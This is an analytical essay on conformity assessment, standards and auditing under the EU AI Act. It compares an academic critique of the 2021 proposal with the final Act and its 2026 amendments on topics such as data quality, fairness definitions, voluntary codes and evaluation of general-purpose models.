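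They also asked how often notified bodies would audit a provider's quality management system, and whether these periodic audits were the same as the reassessments needed to renew a certificate. Annex VII still sets no interval. It treats the audits as surveillance of a quality management system that the body has already approved, which suggests that they are separate checks between renewals. The Act limits certificates for Annex III systems to four years, down from five in the proposal.

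The rules cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, such as a hiring tool that an employer builds for itself, as well as systems aimed at the market. Another complaint about the proposal, that it left out internal systems, which can also pose ethical risks, was therefore largely mistaken. Systems developed and used solely for scientific research are exempt.

Mökander and colleagues objected that a provider had to report an incident once it had established a causal link between its system and the harm, which is difficult when harm results from a long, indirect chain of events. They left out that Article 62 of the proposal already accepted a "reasonable likelihood" of a link. The Act keeps this wording, and after a death it requires a report as soon as the provider or deployer suspects a link. But causation is also part of the definition of a serious incident, so a provider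 could argue that it was not "aware" of one until it had connected the harm to its system, and that the 15 days for reporting had therefore not begun.

Commission guidance on serious incidents could settle such questions. The Act required it by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September, almost two months late, and asked for examples of how the duty to report incidents interacts with other reporting rules (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The consultation closed on 7 November. According to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), the aims include early warning for authorities and timely corrective measures. Another law firm, Taylor Wessing (2025), reports that the EU also wants to align its approach with international initiatives such as the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. The 2026 amendment changed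 neither the duty to issue guidance nor its expired deadline.

The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans and a list of the elements every plan must include by 2 February 2026. The amendment instead requires it to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The European Parliament and Council argue that binding uniform rules should exist only where strictly necessary, and that providers need flexibility to fit monitoring to their own organisations.

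Flexibility is a reasonable aim, since a hiring tool and a tumour detector need different data. But a binding list would have given authorities a common minimum for judging every plan, perhaps including a rule on comparing groups. Without one, an authority that finds a plan inadequate has to argue from the general wording of Article 72. The procedural guidance the paper requested will therefore arrive late and in a weaker form than the Act first provided for. Providers of Annex III systems will have three months between the template deadline and the start of the high-risk rules, and they need a finished plan before they can complete their conformity assessment.

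## What auditors measure against: vague terms, missing standards and voluntary codes

Conformity assessment and post-market monitoring both compare a system with the requirements for high-risk systems, so neither is much use if those requirements are too vague to check. This is the first gap that Mökander and colleagues list. They argue that an audit needs a realistic benchmark, and that parts of the proposal were too abstract or too ambitious to provide one. Companies tend to treat a rule they cannot translate into practice as a formality, and a requirement that nobody can meet discredits the whole framework. On the second point, Mökander and colleagues draw on Michael Power's description of audits as rituals that build trust, and they infer that audits must normally end in a pass.

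### Data sets "free of errors"

The main example is data quality. Article 10(3) of the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the *Artificial Intelligence Act* required training, validation and testing data to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete. An auditor could have applied this rule easily, but nearly every system would have failed, because even one mislabelled record in a file of 100,000 job applications is an error.

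The European Union's *Article 10* (2024) sets weaker data requirements than the Act's earlier draft. Data must still be relevant, but need only be representative enough for the system's intended purpose, and free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible".

If an auditor draws 1,000 of the 100,000 applications at random and finds 20 with a wrong label, the error rate in the whole file is probably between 1% and 3%, but the Act sets no rate to compare this with. The auditor has to judge whether the provider could have done better, which depends on what more checking would have cost and what other providers manage. The new wording shifts the test from the data to the provider's effort. Records can provide some evidence of that effort, for instance by showing that two people labelled each application independently and how they settled disagreements, but two competent auditors could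 still reach opposite verdicts on the same file.

It is also unclear what counts as an error. A dataset that labels past employees by whether their manager rated them as good may record every rating accurately and still contain the manager's prejudices. The Act deals with this separately by requiring providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination.

### How standards are meant to turn phrases into tests

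Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. The Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, whose expert committees draft the standards. The Commission then checks each finished standard and publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. From then on, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers, though an authority can still show that the provider does not. A standard for training data could fix a sample size and a maximum error rate, but because uses differ so much, it would more probably prescribe a procedure for the provider to set and justify its own limit.

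Work on the standards is far behind schedule. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission requested them in May 2023, when the Act was still a draft, and set a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed it. In June 2025 the Commission updated the request and extended the deadline to August, which they also missed.

One standard, EN 18286 on quality management systems, is now in place. European Parliament Research dates its publication to October 2026, when its reference appeared in the Official Journal, but CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) had already announced it in July. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), the standard was adopted on 12 July and became applicable on 14 October through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Providers that follow EN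 18286 are therefore presumed to comply with the requirements of the Act that it covers.

CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) describes the quality management standard as translating legal requirements into practical processes "which can be verified", including measures on risk management, human oversight and data quality. This is progress for auditors, but the standard covers the organisation rather than the AI system. Auditors can use it to check that a company has a procedure for cleaning its data, has put someone in charge of it and follows it, but not to decide whether a 2% error rate is acceptable in a hiring tool. The other standards, which should deal with such questions, were still in development in October 2026. Until they are ready, biometric providers also lack the standards they need to avoid a notified body.

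Standards on these matters involve political choices. For example, how much worse a hiring tool may perform for a minority is partly a question of rights, and experts on a technical committee are not obviously the right people to answer it. Outsiders also find it hard to follow the committees' work. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the process more transparent.

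Researchers tried to fill the gap early. In March 2022, Floridi, Mökander and four colleagues at Oxford published capAI, a procedure for assessing whether an AI system conforms to the proposal. It has three parts:

- An internal review protocol takes the company through the design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement of a system. The company can keep the results confidential.
- A summary datasheet collects the information that the provider would have to enter in the EU database.
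- An external scorecard informs customers and the public about the system's purpose, values, data and governance.

capAI answers the complaint that the proposal did not explain how to carry out an assessment, and the scorecard would give outsiders more than the Act does. It does less for the problem of benchmarks. A provider using it would document its data checks but would still decide for itself how many errors to accept. Following capAI also creates no presumption of compliance, because only standards referenced in the Official Journal and the Commission's common specifications can do that.

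### What counts as AI, and as high-risk

The proposal defined AI as software built with any technique listed in its Annex I, which included machine learning, expert systems, statistical approaches, and search and optimisation methods. Mökander and colleagues objected that the only thing these techniques have in common is that they process data. They argued that a narrower scope would let auditors and authorities direct their resources better.

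The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) drops the list and defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions (Article 3(1)). A recital excludes systems that only execute rules written entirely by people. Commission guidelines from February 2025 also exclude basic data processing and very simple forecasts, such as predicting a price from its past average.

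This definition is narrower, but its boundary is odd from an auditor's point of view. It covers a hiring filter trained on past decisions but probably not one that awards points under a fixed scheme written by the personnel department, although the second can discriminate just as much. The paper's conclusion praises the risk-based approach for putting less weight on whether a system is labelled "AI" and more on what people use it for, but the Act achieves this only for systems that meet its definition.

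Critics said a closed list of high-risk uses was too rigid. Mökander and colleagues cite the EU's data protection authorities, who warned of a "black-and-white effect", and name three omissions: military AI, insurance premiums and health research. The Act adds risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance to Annex III. It excludes military systems, as the proposal did. The list was also less fixed than critics suggested, because both the proposal and the Act let the Commission add uses within the list's eight areas. The Act also lets the Commission remove uses.

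Article 6(3) of the Act softens the black-and-white effect from the other side. A system whose use is on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a human has already completed.
- It detects patterns or deviations in earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews its findings.
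- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people always stays high-risk, so a tool that scores job applicants could not qualify for the exemption. Software that converts CVs into a common format could.

The exemption makes the law more proportionate but adds another vague threshold. The provider is the first to judge whether its system poses a "significant risk". An authority that disagrees can reclassify the system, and can fine the provider if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems* reports that the Commission wants to assess linked systems as a whole if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. That would stop a company from splitting a hiring tool into four modules and claiming the exemption for each one.

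The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) narrowed the high-risk category for products by redefining "safety component". A system performs a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for convenience, user assistance or better performance do not count. This definition is easier to verify than the old one because an auditor can start from the provider's statement of purpose, but providers can also influence the result somewhat by how they word that statement.

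### Manipulation and emergency exceptions

Article 5 of the proposal prohibited systems that use "subliminal techniques" to materially distort a person's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. In discussing conceptual precision, Mökander and colleagues pointed out that digital products inevitably influence their users, for example by nudging them, and asked which distortions the Commission meant. The question was fair, although their quotation leaves out "materially" and the kinds of harm, which makes the ban look vaguer than it was.

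The Act's version is wider and more precise. It adds purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and it covers effects as well as intentions. To be banned, a technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A company could test part of this by giving a random half of its users a version of an app without the suspect feature and comparing what the two groups buy. The experiment would not settle when impairment is "appreciable" or harm "significant". Auditors do not have to run it, because conformity assessments check the requirements for high-risk systems, not the bans.

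The 2026 amendment added a ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, which has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as systems that lack adequate safeguards and for which such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". Reproducibility is a good criterion for auditing because an auditor can enter the same requests repeatedly and count how often the safeguards fail. According to a recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, but "sufficiently" is again not quantified.

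Mökander and colleagues also found the grounds for skipping a conformity assessment too broad. Article 47 of the proposal let an authority authorise a high-risk system before its assessment was complete "for exceptional reasons" of public security, life and health, environmental protection, or the protection of key industrial and infrastructural assets. Mökander and colleagues wanted a narrower definition, and suggested that court rulings on exceptions to internal market law could help interpret the existing one. They did not mention that the authorisation was temporary, or that the authority had to conclude that the system met the substantive requirements.

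Article 46 of the Act keeps the grounds and both limits, and goes further in the direction the paper warned about. In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities may start using a system before getting permission, as long as they request it without undue delay during or after the use. If permission is refused, they must stop at once and discard the results, but police may already have acted on a face match from an unassessed system.

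### The AI Board and the AI Office

National authorities in 27 countries could interpret even common benchmarks differently. The proposal gave the job of preventing this to a European Artificial Intelligence Board, which the Commission would chair. Mökander and colleagues found the board's mandate unclear and the Commission's control over it possibly excessive. They feared that national enforcement would be uneven, as it had been with EU data protection law.

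Under Articles 65 and 66 of the Act, each member state sends one representative to the European Artificial Intelligence Board, and one of them chairs it. The Commission attends without a vote, and its AI Office provides the secretariat. The Board coordinates national authorities, issues opinions and recommendations, and has standing subgroups on market surveillance and notified bodies. Brinsa (2026), in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, reports that the Board's ninth meeting, on 17 September 2026, covered enforcement priorities, recent AI incidents and conformity assessment before release. He compares the agenda to the operating plan of "a regulator already running a caseload". This overstates the Board's role, because it advises and cannot decide cases.

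The legislature gave the stronger powers to the AI Office, which the Commission set up in January 2024 as part of its own administration. Centralising some supervision there reduces the risk of fragmentation, but it does not address the other part of the complaint, the lack of independence from the Commission.

### Conflicts between values

Some benchmarks conflict even when each is clear. Mökander and colleagues mention that accuracy can conflict with privacy, and that some definitions of fairness exclude one another. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for jobs, and 50 of the first group and 30 of the second are qualified. A perfect filter invites exactly those 80 people. This satisfies equality of opportunity, because qualified applicants from both groups have the same chance, but violates demographic parity, which requires inviting the same share of each group.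 Also inviting 20 unqualified applicants from group B would achieve parity without rejecting anyone qualified. However, equally unqualified applicants from group A would get no invitation, which violates individual fairness, the requirement to treat similar people alike. Only useless filters, such as one that invites everybody, satisfy all three definitions.

The proposal did not rank such values. It required the technical documentation to record trade-offs between technical solutions, which the paper welcomed. The paper argued that companies should be free to make justifiable trade-offs within the law, but that regulators should offer guidance on how to set priorities. The Act keeps the documentation duty and calls for an "appropriate balance" when providers combine measures to meet different requirements. It does not choose a definition of fairness.

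An auditor can therefore check that the provider of the hiring filter chose a definition, gave reasons and met its own target, but cannot fault the choice itself under the Act unless the result breaks another law, such as the ban on discrimination. Leaving the choice open is defensible because the right definition for a hiring tool may be wrong for a tumour detector, but it is harder to defend letting the provider keep its choice secret.

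The legislature has eased one conflict, between privacy and fairness. A provider cannot easily test for ethnic bias without data on ethnicity, which data protection law restricts. The 2026 amendment permitted deployers of high-risk systems to process such data for this purpose, and the permission now also covers providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, under the same safeguards.

### Voluntary codes and ethics-based auditing

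Mökander and colleagues expected a demand for audits that go beyond legal compliance. Law can lag behind fast-moving technology, and a lawful decision may still deserve scrutiny. Article 69 of the proposal left room for such audits by encouraging voluntary codes of conduct. For example, the maker of a video game could choose to meet the data quality rules for high-risk systems, and the provider of a hiring tool could commit to a more diverse development team. An ethics-based audit would then check whether the company follows its code.

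They compare such audits to environmental certification and nutritional labels, and argue that companies can expect lower legal and financial risks, better public relations and a competitive advantage. However, a company gets most of the publicity from claiming to develop its products responsibly, whether or not the claim is true. A nutritional label is useful because a laboratory can test the food, whereas few customers can tell whether a company developed a hiring tool "responsibly".

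The paper warns of "ethics shopping", in which a company picks principles that justify what it already does, and "ethics bluewashing", in which it makes unsubstantiated claims to look more ethical than it is. It proposes that an independent entity authorise organisations to audit whether providers keep to their voluntary codes. The structure for designating notified bodies could be extended to do this. The paper adds that a duty to prove adherence would not make the codes compulsory, because a company would remain free not to adopt one.

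The legislature did not take up this proposal. Under Article 95, the AI Office and the member states must encourage codes, including "related governance mechanisms". Codes that go beyond the requirements for high-risk systems should have clear objectives and performance indicators, as in the proposal, and may cover ethical guidelines, environmental impact or accessibility. Nobody has to check the indicators, and nobody authorises auditors to do so. Article 112 requires the Commission to evaluate the codes' effectiveness by August 2028, but this reviews the policy, not individual companies.

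Older consumer law gives some protection. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a company that breaks a code it claims to follow can be found to have misled consumers, if the commitment is firm and verifiable. A promise to publish error rates by sex every year might qualify, while a promise to "respect human dignity" would not. The paper's proposal would still be useful, because the directive gives companies a reason to keep their codes vague and does little about hiring tools, which are bought by employers, not consumers.

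### General-purpose models

The Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models, which the paper predates, has its own rules on evaluation. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, which tries to provoke dangerous behaviour. It does not require an outside evaluator. The voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 also requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test such a model, unless it is at least as safe as a comparable model already assessed or they cannot find suitable evaluators despite an early search. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must also assign responsibility for "risk assurance" within the company, separately from risk ownership and oversight. Following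 the Code does not create a presumption of compliance, and the Commission had not requested a harmonised standard for these models by October 2026. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts if the provider's information is insufficient or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk. Signatories of the Code therefore accept more outside testing of these models than the Act requires of most providers of hiring tools.
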